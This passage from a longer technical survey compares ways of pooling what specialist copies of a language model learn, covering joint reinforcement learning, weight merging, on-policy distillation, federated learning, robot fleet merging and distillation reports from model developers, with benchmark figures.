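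The sequential model learned instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering through reinforcement learning, and it lost some of its mathematical ability during the last stage. In several earlier experiments, by contrast, sequential reinforcement learning barely affected old skills.

Plain averaging kept about a third of the gains from three specialists, as expected if averaging only dilutes each specialist's weight changes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, averaged five specialists and kept 0.25 of the gains in a 4-billion-weight model and 0.16 in an 8-billion-weight one, close to the expected fifth. The match is partly coincidental, since test scores need not rise in proportion to weight changes. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also averaged five specialists but kept 0.47 of the gains, perhaps because training in one domain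 improved the others more in that study.

Ma and colleagues also repeated their procedure, training new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the pooled student and then distilling them back into it. The mean retained gain, still measured against the original specialists, rose from 0.937 to 0.986. A collective of copies could work in similar cycles, starting each round from the latest pooled model.

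### The cost of training jointly

*To Mix or To Merge* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then trained specialists from it in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. The specialists averaged 60.2 over nine benchmarks, each tested in its own domain. Joint reinforcement learning reached 61.2, on-policy distillation 61.6, and the best of six weight merges 61.0.

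Joint training used 58.3 per cent of the computing that the five specialists and the distillation used together. It used 64 per cent of what the specialists used alone, which is the right comparison for weight merging. When the researchers gave each specialist only 200 steps, so that the total matched the joint run's 1,000, the merged model averaged 57.0 and fell well behind. The savings from joint training matter less to a collective whose copies have already trained on their jobs, because it would have to repeat that work.

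The two models have similar averages but differ on individual problems. The researchers compared the jointly trained model with the mathematics specialist on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each. They report gains on 16 problems and losses on 11, but the scores they print for each problem show 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. Only four gains and three losses exceed two standard errors, including a rise in success from 5 to 55 per cent on one problem and a fall from 81 to 58 per cent on another.

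Joint training also damaged an ability that none of the nine benchmarks measured. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model's judgements scored 83.3 on average. The merged model scored 82.3 and the distilled one 81.0, but the jointly trained model scored 58.1. Part of the drop may be a formatting problem, because the test counted any reply without a readable verdict as a judgement of "insufficient".

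### Mathematics, science and code

Training on one domain can improve another, but the benefit is often larger in one direction. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mathematics training raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 42.7 to 58.5, more than science training did (to 53.8). In Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model, mathematics training raised the score on the same benchmark from 57.2 to 61.8, nearly as much as science training did (to 62.2). In the other direction, science training raised their 8-billion-weight model's score on the mathematics test AIME 2026 from 14.6 to 19.1, while mathematics training raised it to 39.9.

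Training on code helps mathematics less. The coding specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* gained 5.6 points on AIME 2024, but coding barely changed the mathematics scores of Wu and colleagues' larger model. Results also differ for instruction following, which added 11.8 points on AIME 2024 in *To Mix or To Merge* but had little effect on reasoning in Wu and colleagues' study. The starting models may explain these differences. Wu and colleagues used finished chat models, while *To Mix or To Merge* used a model that had never had reinforcement learning, so almost any kind of training may have helped it.

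The task vectors show the same grouping, but faintly. In a middle layer of Wu and colleagues' models, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and science vectors was 0.02 at the smaller model size and 0.05 at the larger. It was about 0.01 between mathematics and code. For every pair that included instruction following or tool use, it was at most 0.002 in absolute value.

Training on instruction following did the clearest harm, lowering the 4-billion-weight model's tool-use score from 63.9 to 54.1. But when Wu and colleagues pooled all five domains, the tool-use score was between 71.3 and 72.4 with each of the three main methods, about the same as the tool-use specialist's 72.2. The harm appeared only when the training included no tool use. A developer who predicts the results of pooling from specialists' side effects may therefore be too pessimistic.

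### Equal averages and unequal losses

The average scores of Wu and colleagues' three methods were within 1.4 points of each other at both model sizes, but the gap reached 8.6 points on a single benchmark. The next table shows the benchmarks where the methods differed most. IFBench tests whether a model follows unfamiliar instructions about the form of its answer.

| | AIME 2025, 8 billion weights | AIME 2026, 8 billion weights | IFBench, 4 billion weights | IFBench, 8 billion weights |
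|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 14.6 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Specialist | 39.2 | 39.9 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 41.4 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Joint training | 45.7 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.1 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 42.8 |

On IFBench, the merged and jointly trained models were 4.9 to 9.2 points behind the specialist. Training on the other domains doesn't improve instruction following, so a jointly trained model's progress depends on how many instruction-following prompts it sees. These made up 19 per cent of the mixture, or about 19,500 prompts, while the specialist had trained on 38,400. Distillation used the same share but kept nearly all of the specialist's gain, because the teacher's feedback on every token makes each prompt more informative.

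In mathematics, the larger jointly trained model beat the specialist by 6.5 and 7.3 points after training on only two thirds as many mathematics prompts. Training on science and code evidently compensated for the missing prompts. However, the joint run used 3,138 GPU-hours and the specialist used 1,847, so the specialist might have caught up with equal compute.

Some of the merged model's gain in mathematics may come from longer answers and have little to do with combining skills. Wu and colleagues had switched off Qwen3-8B's option to write out long reasoning before it answers. But as they raised the scale of the task vectors from 0.3 to 1, the average answer grew from about 2,000 to 7,300 tokens, and the share of answers that contained such reasoning rose from almost none to about two thirds. They chose a scale of 0.6 to limit this effect, but may not have eliminated it.

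Wu and colleagues then tested whether pooling lets a model solve more problems or only solve the same ones more reliably. They gave the 4-billion-weight models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem from 2025 and 2026, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. All the pooled models beat the starting model with one attempt, but none had a measurable advantage with 32. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so training it to succeed half the time hardly changes the number of problems counted as solved.

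The specialists learned by reinforcement learning from the starting model's attempts, which tends to make solutions the model could already produce more frequent. The experiment therefore shows that pooling can preserve such gains in reliability. It provides little evidence about copies that have learned things the starting model could not have produced, such as a customer's address or the result of a new measurement.

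### Harder problems and combined skills

Most of these benchmarks resemble the tasks the specialists trained on. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested students on problems less like their training tasks. They distilled Qwen3-8B from mathematics teachers, using one or more of three training sets. On benchmarks close to the training, the students achieved 96 to 103 per cent of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 2 to 16 per cent below the model they started from.

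The students inherited some of their teachers' forgetting. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of 11.4 points on the harder problems, and students with one such teacher lost 8.6. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, while models trained by joint reinforcement learning on the same mixtures lost 15.7. Students still lost 3.0 points when their teacher was Qwen3-32B, which generally outperformed the starting model.

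Wang and colleagues grouped the benchmarks in a way that exaggerates the contrast. They counted a benchmark as close to the training if every specialist kept more than 97 per cent of the starting model's score on it, so the harder group consists, by definition, of benchmarks on which at least one specialist had got worse. A small controlled experiment avoids this circularity. A teacher with 100 million weights was trained on arithmetic problems that took 11 to 14 operations. Its student kept 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's gain on such problems, and 76 to 86 per cent on problems of 15 to 17 operations, on which neither had been trained.

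Wang and colleagues also taught students two skills separately and tested them on tasks that need both. Across three pairs of skills, the distilled students scored 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher:

- After lessons in code and in tool use, the student fixed 8.1 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The starting model fixed 6.6 per cent and the teacher 9.8.
- After lessons in code and in long documents, the student improved at both, but on questions about long code files it stayed at the starting model's 44 per cent. The two teachers scored 50 and 58.
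- After lessons in mathematics and in long documents, one combined test rose from 55.4 to 60.6 and another slipped from 50.9 to 49.8.

On average, joint reinforcement learning scored 26 per cent below the best teachers, no better than distillation at 24 per cent below. It led on the long code files with a score of 46, but that test has only 50 questions, so the lead is a single question.

These teachers were larger outside models that could already do the combined tasks, so the student's size explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it, because the students came within 5 per cent of their teachers on the separate skills. A toy experiment is closer to a collective of AI copies, because its specialists shared a starting model. One specialist learned an arithmetic operation A, another learned B, and the test was to apply both, in either order. The specialists managed this 1 to 2 per cent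 of the time. A student distilled from them averaged 78 and 74 per cent on the two orders, and a jointly trained model averaged 93 and 90. Separately taught skills can therefore combine in one model, but in this case they combined better when the model practised both with feedback on whether its answers were right.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for the losses on harder problems. The most successful was to replace a tenth of the easy training problems with more varied ones. With Qwen3-32B as teacher, the student then beat the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. But the added problems may have been similar enough to the harder benchmarks that the student didn't have to generalise as far.

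The second remedy edits the student's attention weights after training:

W_patched = W_student − α(Δ_teacher − Δ_student R)

Each Δ is a model's change from the starting weights, and R is the rotation that brings the student's change as close as possible to the teacher's. With α = 0.4, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 to 65.0 per cent, just short of the starting model's 65.8.

The third is a form of replay in which the developer adds prompts from another domain, such as code, and uses the starting model as the teacher for them. AIME 2025 rose to 67.5 per cent, and the score on the easy training problems fell by only 0.2 points, but three of the eight harder or more distant tests didn't improve. Each AIME score is based on 240 attempts, with a standard error of about three points, so the evidence for both of these remedies is still limited.

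### Why the rankings disagree

Two more comparisons help explain the conflicting results. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) pooled three specialists in each of two settings. One combined mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other combined three agent tasks, which were household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. Yang and colleagues pooled specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following. To allow comparison across studies, the table shows each pooled model's total improvement divided by the specialists' total improvement. The merging column shows results for task arithmetic, except for Xie and colleagues, who chose the merging recipe that did best on validation questions.

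| Study and model size | Joint training | Weight merging | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues, 30 billion | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Xie and colleagues, 8 billion, varied skills | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Xie and colleagues, 8 billion, agent tasks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
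| Yang and colleagues, 3 billion | – | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Each method comes first in at least two rows, but many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. When Xie and colleagues repeated their 8-billion-weight runs on varied skills with different random seeds, the standard deviation was between 0.02 and 0.06 on this scale, depending on the method.

Tuning accounts for much of the rest. Changing only the learning rate moved the validation score of supervised fine-tuning by up to 11.3 points. The best rate for fine-tuning was also about five times the best rate for on-policy distillation, so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Run length also matters. Wu and colleagues trained the joint model for 800 steps, and at step 300, where the specialist and distillation runs ended, it was behind both.

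After tuning each method separately, Xie and colleagues found almost no difference between on-policy distillation and ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers. On the 8-billion-weight model, both kept 98 to 99 per cent of the specialists' gains. Distillation used 15 times as many GPU-hours for training in the first setting and 23 times as many in the second, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' answers. They also reran four published comparisons, one of which had several teachers. When they tuned fine-tuning on successful answers better, the advantage of on-policy distillation fell from between 5.5 and 34.3 points to between 0.1 and 2.8.

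This result probably differs from the experiments in which supervised fine-tuning erased old skills because of where the training answers came from. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning from the student's starting point write answers much like the student's, and Shenfeld and colleagues had found that imitating such a model caused no extra forgetting in their digit experiment. When Xie and colleagues gave a student with 1.7 billion weights teachers with 8 billion, fine-tuning kept 93 per cent of the teachers' gains in the first setting and 99 per cent in the second, but lowered scores on other tasks by 9.2 and 14.8 points. On-policy distillation kept 77 and 73 per cent of the gains and lowered scores on other tasks by 2.3 and 3.3 points. Either method could therefore rank first, depending on whether the experimenter counts the losses on other tasks.

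The ranking of the methods also depends on the domains. Averaged over four model sizes, weight merging kept 97 per cent of the gains from the varied specialists and 88 per cent of those from the three agent specialists. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the agent tasks overlapping more, which creates more room for conflict. Merging also kept more of the gains in larger models, from 87 per cent at 1.7 billion weights to 99 per cent at 8 billion.

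The choice of baseline also affects the scores. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mathematics specialist was better at science than the science specialist. Measuring against the best specialist on each benchmark, as in Xie and colleagues' study, lowers distillation's score in the first row from 1.11 to 1.06 and task arithmetic's from 1.00 to 0.96.

The same method can give different results on the same released models when different groups run it. Yang and colleagues measured 31.4 for plain on-policy distillation and 31.5 for merging. Xie and colleagues ran plain distillation from the same checkpoints and got 32.6. The gap between the two groups' distillation scores is about ten times the gap between the two methods in Yang and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues got their best score, 32.2, by merging first and then distilling, although the code score fell by about a point during distillation.

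### From five domains to thousands of tasks

None of these comparisons pooled more than five domains, and the choice of domains raises the averages. Five of Wu and colleagues' eight benchmarks test mathematics, science or code, and training on one of these subjects tends to help with the others. IFBench better represents tasks that get no such help, and on it merging and joint training kept only 0.5 to 0.7 of the specialist's gain. If most of a collective's tasks also get little help from the others, these five-domain results overstate how well those two methods would work.

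Each task's share of a training mixture also shrinks as tasks are added. Wu and colleagues' joint run used about 102,000 prompts, which would give a thousand tasks about 100 each if divided equally. Even 19,500 prompts were too few for the joint model to match the specialist at instruction following. Merging similarly dilutes each specialist's contribution. Distillation needs fewer prompts per task but requires a teacher for every task. Wu and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours to train each specialist, so training a thousand would take about a million. A collective may already have trained its specialists in the course of its work, but it would still have to keep them all available to mark answers.

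When a thousand copies each repair a different program, their tasks may have more in common than mathematics and instruction following do, and what one copy learns may help the others. Five domains form only 10 pairs that could help or harm each other, but a thousand tasks form 499,500, too many to test. A developer would have to group the tasks and hope that those within a group behave alike.

The groups need labels, which were given in these experiments. On-policy distillation uses the label to choose a teacher, so a request that needs both legal and coding knowledge is as hard to assign to one teacher as it is to route to one specialist. Labels can also be too broad. If "customer service" has one teacher, the student learns that teacher's returns policy for every shop. Giving each shop its own teacher brings back contradictory lessons, because the label determines which teacher grades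 the answer, but the student doesn't see the label unless the developer also puts it in the prompt.

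## Experiments with populations of learners

The comparisons so far pooled at most five domains of language-model training, with one research team controlling all the data. Other researchers have studied larger groups of learners that each hold their own data and share only updates. This work began with mobile phones, where a keyboard could learn from what its owner types, but the owner may not want that text to leave the phone.

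### Federated averaging

At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for such cases. A central server keeps the shared model, and the phones, or clients, keep the data. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, has three steps:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current weights.
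2. Each client makes one or more passes over its own data, taking a gradient step after each small batch.
3. The clients send back their new weights, and the server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.

If every client takes a single step on all its data, a round is equivalent to one step of joint training, as when Hinton's copies average after every step. But phones upload slowly and can take part only a few times a day, so McMahan and colleagues had each client take many steps before averaging. This cut the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

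They also tested whether averaging works after long separate training. Two small networks each trained for 240 steps on a different set of 600 handwritten digits. When both had started from the same random weights, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Averaging failed badly when they had started from different weights. As in a model soup, however, both networks were learning the same task, so what they learned was unlikely to conflict.

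### Client drift

When clients hold different kinds of data, each one's local steps pull it towards its own optimum. This is client drift, and averaging doesn't always cancel it. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two clients with equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is 2(θ − 1)² and client B's is ½(θ + 1)². Their optima are 1 and −1, but A's loss curves four times as sharply, so the lowest average loss is at θ = 0.6, closer to A's optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, federated averaging settles at these points:

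| Local steps per round | Final shared weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Very many | 0 | 1.25 |

With very many local steps, each client reaches its own optimum, 1 or −1, and averaging the two gives 0. This average weights both clients equally, even though A loses more by moving away from its optimum. More rounds don't help, because the clients drift apart again in each one.

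Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, correct each local step. Client i keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average c of all the clients' estimates, and the local step becomes

θ ← θ − η(gᵢ − cᵢ + c)

where gᵢ is the client's current gradient. At θ = 0.6, A's gradient is −1.6 and B's is 1.6, so c is zero. If the clients use these values as their estimates, A's corrected gradient is 4(θ − 1) + 1.6, which equals 4(θ − 0.6), and B's is (θ + 1) − 1.6, which equals θ − 0.6. Both clients now head for 0.6 however long they train. As *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains, the ideal correction for each client cancels its gradient at the joint optimum. Clients don't know that gradient in advance. They start with estimates of zero, and after each round they can replace them with the average gradient they have just computed. Each client has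 to store its estimate between rounds, and client and server exchange twice as many numbers.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters divided among 100 clients. In one version they sorted the images by character, so each client had images of only a few characters. In the other, a tenth of each client's images came from a random mix of all characters. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier took to reach 50 per cent accuracy.

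| Local passes per round | Averaging, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | Averaging, 10% mixed | SCAFFOLD, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

Training with one gradient step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted data. Federated averaging with five or more local passes took more rounds, even though it did more work in each. With 20 local passes, mixing in a tenth of common data cut the number of rounds from over 1,000 to 18, while SCAFFOLD cut it to 266. A developer who can give every copy a small sample of the other copies' records should probably try that first.

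Drift did less damage in a small neural network. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, federated averaging reached 78.7 per cent accuracy and SCAFFOLD 80.1 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for taking one step per round. Karimireddy and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

SCAFFOLD helps the clients find the weights with the lowest average loss, but those weights may still work badly for some clients. In the one-weight example, B's loss at 0.6 is 1.28, but B could have reached zero by training alone.

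### Participants who did better alone

Most early studies of federated learning reported one accuracy for the whole population. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) tested whether each participant gained by taking part. They trained a shared model with 10 million weights to predict the next word, using a month of posts from 80,000 Reddit users. They then trained a separate model from scratch on each user's posts and compared it with the shared model on that user's later posts.

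The shared model did worse than the user's own model for 7,377 users, or 9.2 per cent. That is the kind of negative transfer expected when some members of a population lie far from its average. Two common safeguards made the problem worse:

| How the server combined updates | Users better off alone | After local adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 0.04% |
| Averaging with limits on each update and added noise, for privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% |
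| Median of the updates, for protection against attackers | 52.15% | 18.72% |

A server that combines updates by taking their median is hard for a few malicious participants to manipulate, but it also discards lessons that only a minority have learned. If 40 of 100 participants raise a weight by 0.1 and the other 60 leave it alone, the average change is 0.04 but the median is zero. A collective of AI copies would face the same tradeoff, because a rare but correct lesson can look much like an error or an attack.

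The users who did better alone tended to write short, simple posts unlike anyone else's, such as one that repeats "gucci gang". When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without these 7,377 users, its average accuracy fell only from 20.02 to 20.01 per cent. Even on the excluded users' own posts, accuracy fell only from 20.3 to 20.1 per cent, so the shared model had learned very little from their data. With 100 participants in each of 5,000 rounds, an average user took part about six times, and each time updates from 99 others diluted that user's update.

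In local adaptation, each participant trains the finished shared model further on their own data. Yu and colleagues tried four methods: training all the weights, training only the top layer, elastic weight consolidation, and distillation from the shared model. With plain averaging, training only the top layer worked best overall, and the adapted model was worse than the user's own in only 28 of about 79,000 cases. These counts appear to use the best method for each user, which makes adaptation look slightly better than it is. With median aggregation, nearly a fifth of users were still better off with their own models after adaptation, perhaps because the shared model was a poor starting point for them.

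Adaptation helps the participants, but it replaces the single shared model with 80,000 different ones. In a small experiment on images, the researchers averaged the adapted models again. This raised accuracy from the original shared model's 90.4 per cent to 92.6 per cent when participants had adapted for 50 passes through their data, but lowered it to 89.2 per cent when they had adapted for 100.

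These word predictors are tiny by current standards, and they had no information about a post's author beyond the words already in it. A modern language model could use a user's earlier posts in its context to adjust its predictions without any change to its weights. The share of users harmed would probably be smaller, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### Robots with different bodies

Robots differ from one another more than Reddit users do, because the same command can produce different movements on different machines. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) collected over a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot. They used data from nine robot arms to train shared policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained these policies jointly, with all the data in one place.

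The researchers did not align the robots' coordinate systems, and some datasets recorded positions while others recorded speeds, so the same numbers could mean different motions on two robots. These training examples would conflict if the policy couldn't tell the robots apart, but the camera images usually show which robot it is controlling.

Robots with little data of their own gained from sharing. On five small datasets, a shared policy with 35 million weights had an average success rate 50 per cent higher than the same network trained on one robot's data. Where data was plentiful, the small shared policy lost to the single-robot policy in all three tests:

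| Test | Single-robot policy, 35 million weights | Shared policy, 35 million weights | Shared policy, 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the small network lacked capacity, and that pooling can improve results in data-rich settings if the model is large enough. The larger policy did better on one test, tied on another and was a point behind on the third, so it avoided the loss without showing a consistent gain. It had also trained on images and text from the web, so size was not the only difference. On tests with unfamiliar objects and settings, a shared policy with 5 billion weights succeeded 47 per cent of the time with web pretraining and 1 per cent of the time without it.

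A fairer comparison uses two policies with 55 billion weights and web training, one trained only on data from Google's robot and the other on data from all nine arms. The researchers tested both on Google's robot, using skills that appeared only in the WidowX data. The single-robot policy succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time and the shared policy 75.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the WidowX data from the shared training, the rate fell to 42.8 per cent, so much of the gain came from that data. On unfamiliar objects and settings, the single-robot policy succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the shared policy 61 per cent, so Google's robot gained skills from the WidowX data with almost no loss in its own.

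A large fleet of robots can produce terabytes of video a day, so sending all the recordings to one place may be impractical. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) send only the trained weights. Their method, FLEET-MERGE, averages networks whose hidden units have ended up in different orders. For each robot, it searches for a reordering of the units that makes the averaged network work well, judged only on that robot's own data. During the search, a unit can be partly matched with several others, which lets gradient steps improve the matching. The method then rounds the result to a one-to-one matching. The policies also carry a memory from one moment to the next, so the reordering has to apply to the memory connections too.

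In simulation, repeated merging during training produced one policy that could handle 50 manipulation tasks. By default, the experiments divided the data among five learners, each with its own mixture of tasks. The merged policy's performance declined only gradually when the robots merged less often, but joint training on all the data remained the upper limit.

Copies of one base model can be merged without the reordering. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACE-Brain-0* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images and video. They first trained it on spatial reasoning, such as judging distances and layouts. They then trained one copy of this spatial specialist for driving and another for drones, and merged all three specialists. Finally, they trained the merged model on data about robots handling objects. The table compares this route with two alternatives with the same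 total training budget.

| | Spatial reasoning | Driving | Drones | Robot interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.6 | 47.0 | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| Specialist | 72.5 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| Joint training | 68.0 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 56.8 |
| Sequential training | 67.6 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Merging, then robot data | 78.5 | 72.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |

The jointly trained model scored below the specialists in all four domains and kept only 48% of the drone specialist's gain. The merging route beat the specialists in two domains. It scored 0.6 points lower than them in driving and 3.4 lower for drones, although Gong and colleagues write that it sacrificed nothing in those two domains. For drones it was also no better than sequential training. Drone examples made up a small part of the training data, so a larger share might have improved the jointly trained model.

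Their merging method needs no training data. Each gradient step adds multiples of a layer's inputs to the rows of its weight table, so a task vector retains a trace of the inputs its specialist saw. The method uses that trace in place of real inputs and looks for a merged change τ that minimises

Σ ‖(τ − τᵢ)τᵢᵀ‖² / ‖τᵢ‖²

where τᵢ is specialist i's change to the layer. This penalises differences from a specialist mainly in the directions its own inputs used. Before the robot training, the merged model scored 72.9 in driving and 52.6 for drones, compared with 66.6 and 48.0 for plain averaging.

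The shared spatial training contributed at least as much as the merging. A driving specialist trained directly from the starting model scored 58.1, 14.5 points less than one trained from the spatial specialist. Without the spatial stage, the robot specialist scored 50.8, which was below the starting model. Copies may therefore pool their lessons more successfully if they first learn what their jobs have in common. But most of these tests consist of questions about images and videos, and a model that answers them well may still be unable to steer a car or a drone.

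### Agents that exchange small modules

In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a problem they called SKILL, for shared knowledge lifelong learning. They gave each of 102 agents a different image classification task, with 5,033 image classes in total. Working in parallel, the agents learned all the tasks about 101.5 times as fast as a single agent learning them in turn.

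All the agents had the same large network, which never changed. Each agent trained only a small module for its own task, then sent the other agents that module and a summary of the features that the large network extracted from the task's images. The other agents stored both. To classify a new image, an agent compared its features with the summaries, picked the closest task and used that task's module.

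After the exchange, the agents are identical and each can do all 102 tasks. In that sense they share one set of weights, much like a routed model whose copies all load every expert. But no weight was trained on more than one of the tasks, so the experiment avoids interference instead of testing whether a model can withstand it. The speed-up also doesn't show that the agents helped each other learn, because running 102 independent jobs at once could be up to 102 times faster without such help. As with routing, storage grows with every task, and an agent may pick the wrong module.

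In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) build on designs of this kind to envision a decentralised network in which each agent keeps its own goals, learns many tasks over its lifetime and asks others for knowledge when it needs it. Most federated learning, by contrast, updates one central model, usually for one task. An agent might send examples, a description of its task, an adapter, or a mask that selects which parts of a shared network to use. In one system they describe, agents request masks from each other and combine them to start on a new task. A large language model could similarly obtain the laws of one country or the policies of one organisation from another model, without full retraining.

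It is still hard to find out which of thousands of agents knows what, and there is no standard format for exchanging what they have learned. False or harmful knowledge could spread before anyone noticed, and removing it from every agent might be impossible. Soltoggio and colleagues suggest that agents test what they receive before using it. They also think diversity makes the population safer, because a mistake by one agent among many should do less damage than a mistake by a single central model. Pooling everything into one set of weights removes that protection, since every copy then makes the same mistake.

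### How copies of one large model differ

Communication limits phones much more than it limits copies in a data centre. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of at most one megabyte a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take 23 days to send, compared with 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Copies in a data centre can therefore average their weights often enough to keep drift small, if their developer wants them to. They drift mainly when they work for long periods between updates, or when customers require their data to stay on separate machines.

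Copies also share their starting weights and output format, which robots with different bodies may not. But the copies' tasks may differ more than the federated clients' tasks did. The task was next-word prediction for all 80,000 Reddit users, yet the shared model learned almost nothing from some of them.

The loss also falls on different people. A phone owner who would do better with a model trained only on their own data can opt out of the shared model or adapt it. An AI copy can't choose to do either, and its developer may accept worse results on a rare job in return for a better average. Customers who depend on that job may not notice unless someone measures each task separately, as Yu and colleagues did for each user.

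None of these experiments combined a large pretrained model with thousands of dissimilar learners. The Reddit study had thousands of learners but trained a small network from scratch. ACE-Brain-0 used a modern model but merged only three specialists. SKILL's 102 agents come closest to a collective with many separate jobs, but they never trained the same weights.

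## Records from deployed systems

Companies that sell language models have to pool what their models learn from different tasks on a large scale, because customers expect one model to write software, search the web and hold a conversation. Some publish technical reports on how they train these models, which are larger than those in most experiments and do more kinds of work. But companies write these reports to present a product, and they seldom train a second version just to compare methods.

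### Many teachers, one student

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 1.6 trillion weights and one with 284 billion. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then distilled more than ten specialists into one student, using their feedback on the student's own answers. This distillation entirely replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on mixed domains that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

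DeepSeek says it chose distillation because it largely avoids the drop in performance that often comes with weight merging or mixed reinforcement learning. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was. But the new method takes a lot of engineering, so DeepSeek probably had internal results that justified the effort.

Much of that effort went into reducing noise. A form of distillation that takes less compute scores only the token that the student wrote. In the earlier example with "multiply" and "add", the true divergence is 0.51, but the one-token estimate is −0.59 half the time and 1.61 the other half. DeepSeek writes that this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. For a text of a million tokens, storing these probabilities would take at least 200 gigabytes, at two bytes for each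 of 100 billion numbers. To save space, DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

DeepSeek also keeps the teachers' weights in central storage and loads them on demand, which it says allows a practically unlimited number of teachers. This solves a memory problem but doesn't show whether a student can learn from a hundred teachers as well as from ten.

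Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, seems to have made the same change. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which covers the successor model, mentions reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, then distilled them into one model.

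Specialists trained at different effort levels learn contradictory lessons, since one learns to answer a question at once and another learns to reason about the same question at length. DeepSeek, which also trained such specialists, gives the student a cue that works like the shop's name in the returns example. Each effort level has its own response format, and the highest level also has a special instruction at the start of the prompt.

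*MOPD-Router* (2026) calls this kind of distillation a consensus among leading developers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven teachers, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two. One of Beam's teachers covers reasoning and agent work and the other covers helpfulness, safety and conversation, so each already combines several kinds of task.

The popularity of distilling separate specialists into one model is also weak evidence that interference is severe. Separate specialists let teams work in parallel, each with its own training settings, and a failed run in one domain doesn't delay the others. A company might choose distillation for those reasons even if joint training produced an equally good model. A company that tried distillation and abandoned it would have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest models, disclose much less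 about how they combine skills.

*MOPD-Router* also tests choosing teachers for each token instead of using domain labels. The method uses a teacher's feedback if it would change the student in the same direction as specialist training changed the teacher. On unlabelled prompts, a student with 4 billion weights had an average score of 53.8 with this method and 47.9 with the mean of all three teachers' feedback.

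### What the student keeps

The most detailed public figures come from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. The table below combines two tables of results that Xiaomi's researchers published, one in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and the other in the later paper by Ma and colleagues. It covers the eight tests on which a separate teacher beat the starting student.

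| Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 1.04 |
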